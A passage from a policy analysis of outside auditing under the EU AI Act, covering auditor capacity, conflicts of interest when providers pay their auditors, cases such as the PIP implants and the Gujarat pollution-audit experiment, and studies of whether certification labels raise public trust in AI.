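- paragraph 11, on permanent staff with relevant knowledge, including knowledge of AI

The body must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The 2024 Act already had a version of this rule, with the same four paragraphs but no deadline. The amendment is stricter because it requires these bodies to apply for a full examination.

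The main argument for the rule is capacity. Without it, a manufacturer of brain-scan software might have nobody to assess its product until its country had set up a designation procedure and completed the first applications. A medical notified body also already knows how doctors use scans, how dangerous a missed stroke is and how the manufacturer keeps its records, all of which an AI specialist from outside medicine would have to learn.

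The objection is that nobody may have tested an already notified certifier's skill with AI. Many existing notifications date from before the AI Act, when an authority examining a lift certifier had little reason to ask about training data. If that certifier now has to assess a camera system that stops lift doors from closing on people, it may not think to check whether the developers tested the system on children or wheelchair users.

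How serious this is depends on how authorities interpret the condition. Paragraph 11 expressly requires experience with the relevant types of AI. On a strict reading, a body whose earlier notification did not cover AI skills cannot use the rule. On a looser reading, it would be sufficient for the product law to contain a similar requirement, such as having enough qualified staff for the product concerned. The strict reading fits the words better, but it would exclude many of the bodies the rule is meant to help. The amendment also does not require an authority to confirm that a body meets the condition before it starts, so bodies may at first have to decide for themselves.

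In a recital, the European Parliament and Council describe the transitional power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. If the recital is right, the power ends six months before the high-risk duties for products begin on 2 August 2028, and it helps only manufacturers who seek an assessment early. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but does not expressly end the power then, so a body could argue that it may keep using the power while its application is pending. It would help if the Commission settled this before January 2028.

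The amendment should make applying easier. A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and can reuse its existing documents and certificates. Where a product law provides for it, the body can also submit a single application and go through one combined assessment for that law and the AI Act.

### How many auditors there are

As of early December 2026, there does not seem to be an official count of the bodies designated under the AI Act or of the member states with a working notifying authority. In its November 2025 proposal for the amendment, the European Commission reported delays in designating both national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament research briefing from March, also describes delays in designating authorities. The Future of Life Institute keeps a country-by-country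 overview of the authorities, but in June 2026 it still called this a work in progress and asked readers to supply missing information.

Before the amendment became law, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation could begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted the necessary implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and then assess the devices, and Team-NB expected bottlenecks towards the end of that period. It also pointed out that late standards make each assessment more complex, so the same number of auditors would assess fewer devices.

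Team-NB's members would have to go through the designation procedure, so they have an interest in keeping it light. But their concern has a precedent in their own industry. The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017. In March 2023 lawmakers gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain certificates under those rules, partly because notified bodies did not have the capacity to assess all the devices in time. Those bodies already had experience assessing medical devices and mainly had to adapt to new rules, while AI auditors also have to learn a new subject.

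A shortage of auditors may affect biometric systems more than medical devices. The duties for biometric systems begin on 2 December 2027, eight months earlier, and the transitional rule does not cover them because it applies only to products. If an authority accepted its first applications in February 2027 and took a year to process them, its first auditor with AIB 0201 would start work in February 2028, two months after the station's supplier needed a certificate. Without harmonised standards, the supplier could not choose internal control instead. It could wait for an auditor, but the shortage would give it a reason to launch its software before the deadline, because it could then keep selling the same design without any assessment.

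The AI Office would face the same shortage, because it has to delegate its own assessments to designated notified bodies. It can immediately withdraw a task from a body that performs it badly, but this is useful only if another body can take over.

The Office's own capacity is also limited. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, a few days before it gained power to demand access to the most capable models. The unit can call on outside experts, and a small team of very good evaluators may achieve more than a large average one. But the amendment also extended the Office's exclusive responsibility to AI systems in the largest online platforms. Lawmakers promised the Office "adequate resources" in the amendment, but without prejudice to the EU's budgetary procedure, so it is not guaranteed any particular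 number of posts.

### What is known about auditors' skill

There is very little direct evidence of how good AI auditors are. Notified bodies have hardly begun to assess systems under the AI Act, so nobody can yet compare their certificates with how the systems later performed.

The indirect evidence is discouraging. Lawmakers cited certifiers' inexperience when they limited outside checks in 2024. The audit literature that Davis and colleagues reviewed seldom referred to an established standard, which suggests that new auditors had few shared methods to learn from. The accounting firms' disclaimers about platforms' algorithms could just as easily reflect legal caution as a lack of technical skill.

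Evaluators of general-purpose models have no official designation. The Code of Practice gives only examples of suitable qualifications, and the AI Office's scoring system is still a proposal. For now, the company that makes the model is the first to judge whether its evaluator is qualified. A notified body with the code for generative AI would not necessarily be a good choice, because being able to check a product's documentation doesn't show that a team can test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon.

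A railway company or a regulator wants to know whether an auditor can find the faults in a system, and degrees and years of experience are only indirect evidence of that. Laboratories are assessed more directly through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends several of them the same sample and compares their results. AI auditors could be tested in a similar way. An organiser could give five notified bodies the same face-recognition system with three planted faults: photographs of the same people in the training and test data, three times as many false matches for one group as for another, and test results from a higher alert threshold than any customer would use.

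The Act provides for a group in which notified bodies coordinate their work, and that group could organise such an exercise, though Article 31 does not require one. If only two of the five bodies found the duplicated photographs, the notifying authorities would know that the other three needed more training before certifying anything.

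## How independent is an auditor paid by the company it audits?

An auditor that finds that the station software makes three times as many false matches for one group as for another has to report this to the supplier that hired it. If the supplier can take its next product elsewhere, the auditor has a reason to play down the gap or not look hard for it. The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the Digital Services Act all contain rules against this conflict of interest, but in most cases they let a company choose and pay its own auditor.

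### What the three sets of rules require

| | Notified body (AI Act, Article 31) | External evaluator (Code of Practice) | Platform auditor (Digital Services Act, Article 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Usually the provider | The company that makes the model | The platform |
| Who pays | Usually the provider | Not specified; usually the company | The platform |
| Banned side-services | Consultancy and other work that might conflict with independent judgement | No list, only a general ban on dependence | Non-audit services on the matters audited, from 12 months before the audit to 12 months after it |
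| Rotation | No limit | No limit | At most 10 consecutive years |
| Fees that depend on the result | No express ban | No express ban | Banned |
| Liability | Compulsory insurance, unless the state takes on the liability | No rule | No specific rule |

Article 31, as published by the European Commission, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors must also not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI. A notified body therefore could not advise the station's supplier on how to rebalance its training photographs and then certify the result.

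Article 31 does not expressly ban fees that depend on the result, although the EU's 2008 template for product laws, Decision No 768/2008/EC, does not allow the pay of a notified body's managers and assessors to depend on the number or results of their assessments. A bonus for issuing a certificate would almost certainly breach Article 31's general duty of impartiality anyway. A more realistic worry is an auditor who charges a flat fee and hopes the client will come back, which no express rule in Article 31 addresses.

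The Code of Practice's glossary, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines an independent external evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. The evaluator must also be free to reach its own conclusions, supported by contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies. A strict reading of this definition could exclude anyone who needs the company's fee, while a looser one would include an evaluator with several clients.

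EU law on financial audits is more precise than the Code. Under Regulation (EU) No 537/2014, an auditor must tell a listed company's audit committee if the company has supplied more than 15 per cent of the auditor's fee income in each of the last three years. An AI evaluator that gets €1 million of its €4 million income from one AI company each year would be well above that threshold. Under the Code, it is unclear whether such an evaluator is financially dependent.

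The Digital Services Act has the most detailed rules. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the ban on contingent fees, the ten-year limit on auditing the same platform, and the auditor's commitment not to sell related services for a year after the audit. The European Commission's delegated regulation gives examples of services that could compromise an auditor's independence, including staff training, software maintenance, content moderation and even a single test of a moderation system for the platform's internal use. Firms that audit the platform's accounts remain eligible. The ten-year limit is generous, since a firm that audited a platform in the first round could keep auditing it into the 2030s.

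Before hiring an auditor, the platform must check that the auditor is independent. The Commission expects the platform to review past contracts and write guarantees into the new one, but forbids it to influence the auditor's methods, tests or conclusions. The audit report must include the contract as an annex, so readers can find terms such as EY's agreement with Meta that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. The contract must cover responsibilities, deadlines and disputes, but need not state the fee.

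### How the conflict works

Suppose two notified bodies can assess face recognition. One usually asks for new tests on 200,000 faces from each demographic group, which takes three months. The other usually accepts the supplier's own tests. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the supplier can normally choose any notified body, and either certificate would let it sell throughout the EU. Even an honest supplier therefore has a good commercial reason to choose the second.

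The stricter body will notice that it is losing work. A certificate for the station software lasts at most four years, so the first contract leads to periodic audits, a re-assessment and perhaps work on the supplier's other products, and a body can protect all of that income by being lenient.

Outsiders can't easily tell a careful assessment from a weak one. The notified body does not have to publish its reasons, so the railway company sees only that the software has a certificate. If guards later stop the wrong people, it may take years to trace the problem to a weak assessment, if anyone ever does.

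The Act makes it harder for a supplier to shop around for a notified body, because it cannot apply to two at once, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse. But a supplier can still ask each body informally what tests it expects, or withdraw its application before it is refused.

An auditor can profit from leniency even if being caught would cost 25 times what the client is worth. Suppose, as a rough example, that a strict auditor has a 50 per cent chance of losing a client whose future business would bring €200,000 in profit. Strictness then costs the auditor €100,000 on average. If outsiders have a 1 per cent chance of discovering a lenient audit, and discovery would cost the auditor €5 million, leniency costs only €50,000 on average. An auditor who cared only about money would be lenient. If the chance of discovery rose to 3 per cent, leniency would cost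 €150,000 on average, and the same auditor would be strict.

Most auditors care about more than money, but the conflict of interest can affect even honest ones. They have to decide whether the training data are "sufficiently representative" or a risk is "acceptable", and there are often good arguments on both sides. An auditor who likes the client and hopes to be hired again may give it the benefit of the doubt each time without writing anything false.

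The platform X replaced its auditor, FTI, after a critical audit, which fits this pattern. X may have had other reasons, but another auditor could reasonably conclude that strict auditors lose clients.

### The defence of private auditors

Private auditors have four main answers to this objection:

- Accreditation bodies and public authorities check their work and can end their right to do it.
- They can be sued for a careless audit.
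- They depend on their reputation, and no single client is worth losing it.
- They have specialists whom governments would struggle to hire.

The first answer, if it works, makes discovery more likely, and the next two make it more damaging to the auditor. The reputation argument is strongest for a large certifier with thousands of clients, because one scandal could cost it far more than any one client pays, and weaker for a small AI evaluator with three clients.

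Reputation also works better when customers want a strict auditor. A company that sells bonds may choose a respected accounting firm because investors will lend to it at lower interest rates. A notified body's certificate is mainly a licence to sell, and that licence is legally the same whichever body issues it. Some railway companies may learn which notified bodies do careful work and insist on them, but a supplier whose customers do not insist has little reason to pay for a stricter body.

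The AI Office's small evaluation unit could hardly assess every high-risk system itself, which is a good reason to use private specialists. But a public authority could hire the same specialists, so the company under audit does not need to choose them.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received the implants. TÜV Rheinland, a large and well-known German certifier, was PIP's notified body and assessed the company's quality management system.

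TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The certifier did not examine PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying far too little medical-grade gel for the number of implants it sold. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants ruptured unusually often.

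Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15). In February 2017 the Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty under the medical device law of the time to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But a body that had evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

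The Court also held that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect the people who use the devices, and that national law determines when a careless notified body must compensate them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021 in a case that other women had brought.

The PIP case is evidence against relying on the usual safeguards. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, had official designation, experienced staff and a reputation to protect, yet the fraud continued for years. Liability was slow and uncertain, since the Paris ruling came 11 years after the fraud was discovered. The case does not prove that payment corrupts auditors, because PIP deliberately deceived its certifier, and one chosen and paid by the state might also have missed the fraud if it had announced every visit.

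EU lawmakers responded by requiring notified bodies for many medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. This rule can also apply to AI that is part of such a device. For biometric systems, Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones.

A software company could deceive an auditor more easily than PIP did. The station's supplier might submit one version of its software for assessment and install another, perhaps because the assessed version is too slow. A surprise visit to the supplier's office might not reveal this. A better check would be to copy the software from the station and compare its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file, with that of the version the auditor tested. Annex VII does not require this either.

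If a false match leads to a wrongful arrest, the *Schmitt* ruling suggests that the victim's claim against the notified body would depend largely on national law. The AI Act is a different law from the one in *Schmitt*, and it is stricter in one respect, because a notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out its own. The insurance required by Article 31 should provide money if a victim wins, but it does not make winning easier. It may also weaken the deterrent effect of liability if insurers charge careful and careless auditors the same premium.

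### The Gujarat experiment

Much better evidence on the effect of payment comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many plants there had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and they chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened when the state's pollution regulator changed this arrangement for some of the plants.

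The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- Each plant got an auditor at random and could not choose another.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and measured the pollution again.
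- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the legal limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest or more skilful people.

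The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of the other plants, a modest change relative to how widely emissions varied. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group claimed that audits can contribute to a technology's trustworthiness. This experiment is one of the few in which better audits demonstrably changed what the audited companies did.

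### How far the result carries over to AI

The station's supplier and the plants in Gujarat have similar reasons to prefer a lenient auditor, and the auditors in both cases have similar reasons to oblige them. The pressure to be lenient may be greater under the AI Act, because a supplier that fails its audit cannot sell its system.

The effect is unlikely to be as large in the EU. The old system in Gujarat was badly corrupted, and nobody has shown that European notified bodies misreport on a similar scale. Large certifiers may also have more to lose than the auditors in the experiment. But regulators in Gujarat did not know how bad their system was until someone remeasured the pollution, and no one has yet done the equivalent for AI audits.

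Checking an audit by repeating the measurement is harder for AI. An engineer can put a probe into a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second auditor could measure the station software's false-match rate, but the AI Act sets no limit to compare it with. If two auditors disagree about whether training data are representative enough, it may be impossible to tell which was lenient. Harmonised standards with numerical limits would help keep auditors honest, as well as specifying what to check.

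Random assignment also needs several competent auditors. If only two notified bodies can assess face recognition, an authority can still pick one at random instead of letting the supplier choose, but a busy auditor could delay the product for months. The authority could only pick bodies that have the right designation codes and no existing ties to the supplier, which might leave just one.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it does not show how well each would work alone. This matters for the EU because lawmakers and reformers mostly propose one or two at a time. Random re-testing is probably the easiest to copy. Suppose an authority re-tested a random 10 per cent of the systems that a notified body had certified. A body that had wrongly passed four systems would have about a 34 per cent chance of having at least one of them re-tested. In the earlier calculation, a 3 per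 cent chance of discovery was enough to make strictness worthwhile.

### When the AI Office is responsible for the assessment

The 2026 amendment takes the choice of auditor away from some providers. Article 75(1e), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, makes the AI Office responsible for the pre-market assessment of certain high-risk AI systems that must be assessed by a third party. The Commission entrusts this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf.

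The rule covers AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also covers AI in very large platforms and search engines. The first category excludes systems related to products such as medical devices, so the rule will mainly affect biometric systems. For example, it would apply to a company that used its own language model to build software that detects emotions in callers' voices. A provider that qualifies for internal control can still avoid this assessment.

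The arrangement has some of the features that the researchers introduced in Gujarat:

| Gujarat | Article 75(1e) |
|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body; the Act does not say how it picks one |
| Payment from a central fund | The provider pays the notified body directly |
| Fixed fee | The Act does not say who sets the fee, or how |
| Random re-measurement | None required, but the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body performs it badly |
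| Extra pay for accuracy | None |

Direct payment matters less when the payer cannot choose who gets the next contract. A notified body that hopes for more work under Article 75(1e) has to satisfy the Commission, which has no obvious interest in a lenient assessment. But the same body may also test the provider's other products, and the provider can take that work elsewhere. The provider might also delay payment or dispute the bill if it dislikes the result. Having providers pay into a central fund would prevent this at little extra cost.

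Auditor independence does not seem to have been the main purpose of the new arrangement. According to the amendment's preamble, the Commission should be responsible for these assessments so that the systems can reach the market. Lawmakers had made the AI Office the supervisor of these systems and needed a way to certify them. Whether the arrangement makes auditors more independent will depend on how the Commission selects them and whether it checks their work.

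A public authority can also have a conflict of interest. When a market surveillance authority assesses face recognition for the police, the supplier cannot threaten to switch to another assessor, but the authority and the police may both belong to the same state. The Act reduces this problem by giving the role to data protection authorities or to bodies with similar guarantees of independence.

### Disclosure, waiting periods and other ways to pay

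Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most capable AI companies to be free of commercial and political influence. They propose requiring auditors and companies to disclose their financial relationships, and standardising terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. People who moved between an AI company and an auditor would have to observe a cooling-off period.

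Disclosure is the cheapest of these. A reader of an evaluation report could learn that the company paid the evaluator €1 million, that this was a quarter of the evaluator's income, and that the company could veto publication. But disclosure helps only those who can act on it, such as a railway company that can insist on a different auditor, and not a traveller who walks past the cameras.

Standard terms would more directly address a company's ability to choose a lenient auditor over a strict one. If every evaluator of a general-purpose model had at least 20 business days, the right to publish and the right to choose its own tests, a company could not use competition between evaluators to get weaker terms on those points. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI companies usually give evaluators access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The companies can also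 influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest when people move between AI companies and auditors, but they have greater drawbacks. An engineer who leaves an AI company to join an auditor may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues, and an auditor who hopes for a job at an AI company may be reluctant to annoy a future employer. But few people can test these models well, and many of them have worked for the companies that make them. A two-year ban would stop some of the best evaluators from auditing while their knowledge is still fresh. A rule that barred them only from auditing their former employer would lose less of this expertise.

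Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In one possible model, AI companies would pay a levy into a fund that a public body uses to hire auditors, which would be close to the arrangement in Gujarat. In another, insurers would pay for audits before covering a company against AI accidents, since they would lose money if an audit missed a serious danger. However, an insurer has no financial reason to look for harms that will never lead to a claim, such as people staying away from a demonstration because of the cameras.

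Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal. A government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. In the EU, notifying authorities and accreditation bodies already do some of this for notified bodies, but nobody has an equivalent role for evaluators under the Code.

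Enron is also a useful test of the argument from reputation. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal. Losing its reputation was about as severe as a penalty can be, but fear of that loss had not prevented the audit failure.

Several people who worked on the proposal are at organisations that evaluate AI models, including Apollo Research and METR. These organisations would gain from more demand for audits, though they could also lose clients under stricter rules on independence.

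### Auditors without a contract

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, would not call most of these auditors third parties at all. They distinguish three kinds of audit by the auditor's relationship with the developer:

| Kind of audit | Who does it |
|---|---|
| First-party | The developer's own staff |
| Second-party | A contractor, such as one of the Big Four accounting firms |
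| Third-party | Someone with no contract with the developer, such as a regulator, researcher, journalist or campaign group |

By this definition, a notified body that the provider hires is a second party, even though the AI Act calls its work a third-party assessment. Hartmann and colleagues accept that contractors have some independence, but warn of "audit washing", in which a contractor serves its client's interests and the audit makes a harmful system look respectable.

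Hartmann and colleagues want researchers, journalists and civil society organisations to have access to the data and models they need for their own audits, at least for high-risk systems. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to some platform data. Hartmann and colleagues would extend access to campaign groups and investigative journalists, and they criticise the AI Act for giving such outsiders no comparable right.

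The company cannot dismiss such auditors, and they can investigate harms that no contract lists. For example, after a series of wrongful stops at the station, a travellers' organisation might compare who was stopped with who was on the watchlist, even if the supplier's notified body had never thought to.

Journalists and civil society groups could not easily replace auditors under contract. No one can require a newspaper to check the logging system of every biometric product before sale, and few of those checks would be newsworthy. Civil society groups also need money, and may depend on donors with views of their own. A paid auditor has a reason to overlook faults, but a group that has campaigned against face recognition for years also has a reason to find them.

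The two kinds of auditor can still make each other more honest. If a notified body knows that researchers may later test the same software, it knows that a careless assessment is more likely to be discovered. Researchers would need access to the software after it is sold, which Hartmann and colleagues ask for but the AI Act largely leaves out.

### Auditors that use the audited company's AI

Auditors increasingly use AI to read documents, search logs and test other AI systems. Suppose the firm that audits ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act uses an OpenAI model to search a million conversations for harmful advice. Even if the firm has no financial conflict beyond its fee, it could miss harmful advice that the model misses. If ChatGPT fails to recognise a veiled reference to an eating disorder, a closely related model may well miss it too.

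Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that independence is therefore a matter of degree. They grade an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 in three respects:

| | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Party: who controls the auditor? | The company reviews itself | Another party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access rights |
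| Technology: what do the auditor's AI and the audited AI share? | Components such as the same family of models | No shared components that could make both fail together |
| Evidence: who could have altered it? | The AI agent's own account | Records made in a protected environment that prevents even the company from fabricating them |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor gets a 2 for party if it is a separate organisation paid by the company it audits. An assessment under Article 75(1e) would fall between 2 and 3, since the Commission appoints the auditor but the provider pays.

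If the auditor's AI shares technology with the audited system, the two may miss the same faults. When each misses a fault with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). If each misses 10 per cent of faults, then 1 per cent escape both when the correlation is 0, and 5.5 per cent when it is 0.5. When the correlation is 1, all 10 per cent escape both, so the auditor's AI catches nothing that the audited system misses.

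Adding more tools of the same kind does not help much. When the correlation between them is 0.5, even an unlimited number provide no more information than two independent ones. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes.

In one calculation, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. The audit reveals only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle have seen. This figure depends on assumptions that 90 per cent of the relevant failures are common to both agents and that an internal team reports a fault 60 per cent of the time. The calculation shows how badly several weaknesses can combine, but it does not measure how often real audits fail.

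The rule that the lowest grade decides is also debatable. An auditor who used the audited company's model only to sort documents, and did every important test by hand, would get a 0 for technology, but the audit would be much better than that grade suggests. Ghanem and Al-Bander allow for this to some extent, because a person who repeats a crucial check shares none of the AI's components. They also warn that a badly designed audit can get a high grade and still produce "well-attested irrelevance".

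None of the three EU regimes has an express rule on auditors using the audited company's AI in their work. Article 31 bars notified bodies from involvement in the use of high-risk AI, except for assessed systems that they need for their own operations. But a general-purpose model that an auditor uses to summarise test reports is not normally a high-risk system. The Code's ban on "operational" dependence might cover an evaluator who cannot work without the company's model, though it may have been written with staff and offices in mind.

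Under a modest rule, auditors would name the AI models they used, say which checks relied on them, and have a person or an unrelated system repeat the checks that decided the verdict. OpenAI's first platform auditor could do this voluntarily, so that readers of its report would know whether an OpenAI model had helped to clear ChatGPT.

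## Do outside audits make people trust AI, and with good reason?

In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission wrote that independent assessment "will increase trust". For an audit of face-recognition software at a railway station to do this, the auditor would have to discover something about the software, and travellers would have to hear about it and believe the auditor. The change in trust would be justified only if it brought travellers' trust closer to how trustworthy the software is. If the auditor finds three times as many false matches in one group as in another, people in the group with more false matches should trust the software less than before.

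This is awkward for officials who hope audits will encourage people to use AI. But travellers learn as much from a bad report that makes them warier as from a good one that reassures them.

### Experiments with certification labels

In an early test, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census by age and gender. Each participant imagined AI in one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated how much they would trust it in each, from 0 to 100. They then saw the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label whose auditors check 35 criteria, and rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label.

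Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8 and 5 points, respectively. These effects are small to medium by the usual statistical conventions. But the study had no control group. Everyone rated the same AI before and after seeing a label, so some people may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected.

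De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing a label to only some participants. In their first two experiments, people judged MyJob, an invented AI that decides which job applicants get an interview. The same simple label raised trust in MyJob's competence by about 1 point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and about 2 points in the second. Participants in both were similar, mostly young people living in Germany, so the different results leave the exact size of the effect uncertain. A third experiment, in Britain, also covered university admissions and recommendations for music and television series. The increase in trust was smaller in this experiment and did not differ significantly between high-stakes and low-stakes uses.

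*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result. In the study, 520 people in Germany imagined they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group got an AI adviser called FinBot, with no information about its quality. A second got a FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, a name Germans know from car inspections. A third got a FinBot whose makers had proved mathematically that it would respect the client's preferences, and a fourth got a human adviser. Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed trust in FinBot or the sum people invested.

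*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) also found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI, although trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | Same people before and after seeing a label | Up 9 points out of 100 for high stakes, 7 for low stakes |
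| De Almeida and colleagues, first | 128 | Label or no label | Competence: up 0.95 on a seven-point scale |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second | 232 | Simple label, detailed label or none | Competence: up 2.1 with the simple label, 2.6 with the detailed one |
| De Almeida and colleagues, third | 846 | Detailed label, or a statement that the AI had none | Competence: up about 0.8 on a seven-point scale |
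| Tausch and colleagues | 520 | Certificate, mathematical proof or no information | No significant change |

What participants were told may explain part of the disagreement. Tausch and colleagues told them that FinBot's certificate covered standards and processes, but "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". In their British experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had checked the AI against criteria for trustworthiness, which sounds much more reassuring. If stating a certificate's limits removes its effect on trust, then some of the trust that labels create comes from people reading too much into them. An experiment that varied only the warning could settle this.

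Labels can also affect products that don't have them. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labelled AI had less trust in the competence of an unlabelled one. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a product without a voluntary label may have failed an audit or never been audited. Most providers of high-risk AI in the EU will lawfully assess their own systems, so a popular label could make the public suspicious of companies that have done nothing wrong.

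### What people say and what they do

Most of this evidence is what people say about imaginary products, and the largest survey has a similar weakness. KPMG, which sells AI assurance, and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, and a large majority said that assurance measures, such as independent verification, would make them more willing. They may be right about themselves, but the answer commits them to nothing, and few people would say that a safety check makes them trust a product less.

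Tausch and colleagues asked participants to make a decision about imaginary money. They then told participants that five years had passed and that the adviser had either gained 10 per cent a year or lost 3 per cent. Trust differed by 1.25 standard deviations between the two outcomes, a very large effect, even though participants had read that the market was partly responsible.

People who use an AI themselves also seem to base their trust more on its results than on its certificate. *Certified But Imperfect*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of a 2026 study, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certification raised their trust before they used the AI and made them slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the AI had been, and a certified AI that performed badly disappointed them more than an uncertified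 one that did. Certification led people to follow an unreliable AI's correct advice more often, but to use such an AI well they would also have to reject its wrong advice.

In many of the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk, the people affected have little experience that could show them a certificate is misleading. At a station with AI cameras, for example, a traveller whom the system correctly doesn't flag notices nothing, and one whom guards stop by mistake cannot tell whether that happens once a year or 100 times a day. Job applicants seldom learn why software ranked them low.

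### Can people tell a strict audit from a lax one?

How much a certificate should raise trust depends on how many faulty systems the auditor approves. If a market has 500 sound AI systems and 500 faulty ones, a buyer who picks at random has a 50 per cent chance of getting a sound one.

| | Strict auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound systems certified | 475 | 475 |
| Faulty systems certified | 50 | 400 |
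| Chance that a certified system is sound | 90% | 54% |

A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence a great deal if the auditor is strict, but hardly at all if the auditor is lax. If both kinds of certificate raise trust equally, the lax auditor's certificate misleads people.

Neither Scharowski and colleagues nor de Almeida and colleagues varied the auditor's strictness. Tausch and colleagues came closer by comparing a mathematical proof, which covers every possible input, with a certificate that concerned only standards and processes. Participants who got the proven FinBot felt they understood it better than those who got no information, but did not trust it more. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 with the certificate, but the overall difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. A proof and a process certificate also establish different things,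 so a proper test of strictness would need two audits of the same kind, one of which passes far more faulty systems.

In de Almeida and colleagues' study, a detailed label listing the seven requirements from the AI HLEG's 2019 guidelines raised trust in MyJob's competence by about half a point more than the simple label did. Participants had seen no evidence that MyJob met any of the requirements. This suggests that a lax auditor could easily profit, since any auditor could print the same list.

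People who don't know an auditor's methods can rely on its reputation instead, as those who trusted the issuer in Wischnewski and colleagues' study may have done. This works if the best-known auditors are also strict. It failed on the early web, where sites displayed seals to reassure customers. Benjamin Edelman reported in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had more reason to seek a seal, and TRUSTe did not check them closely enough to keep them out. A competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements did better.

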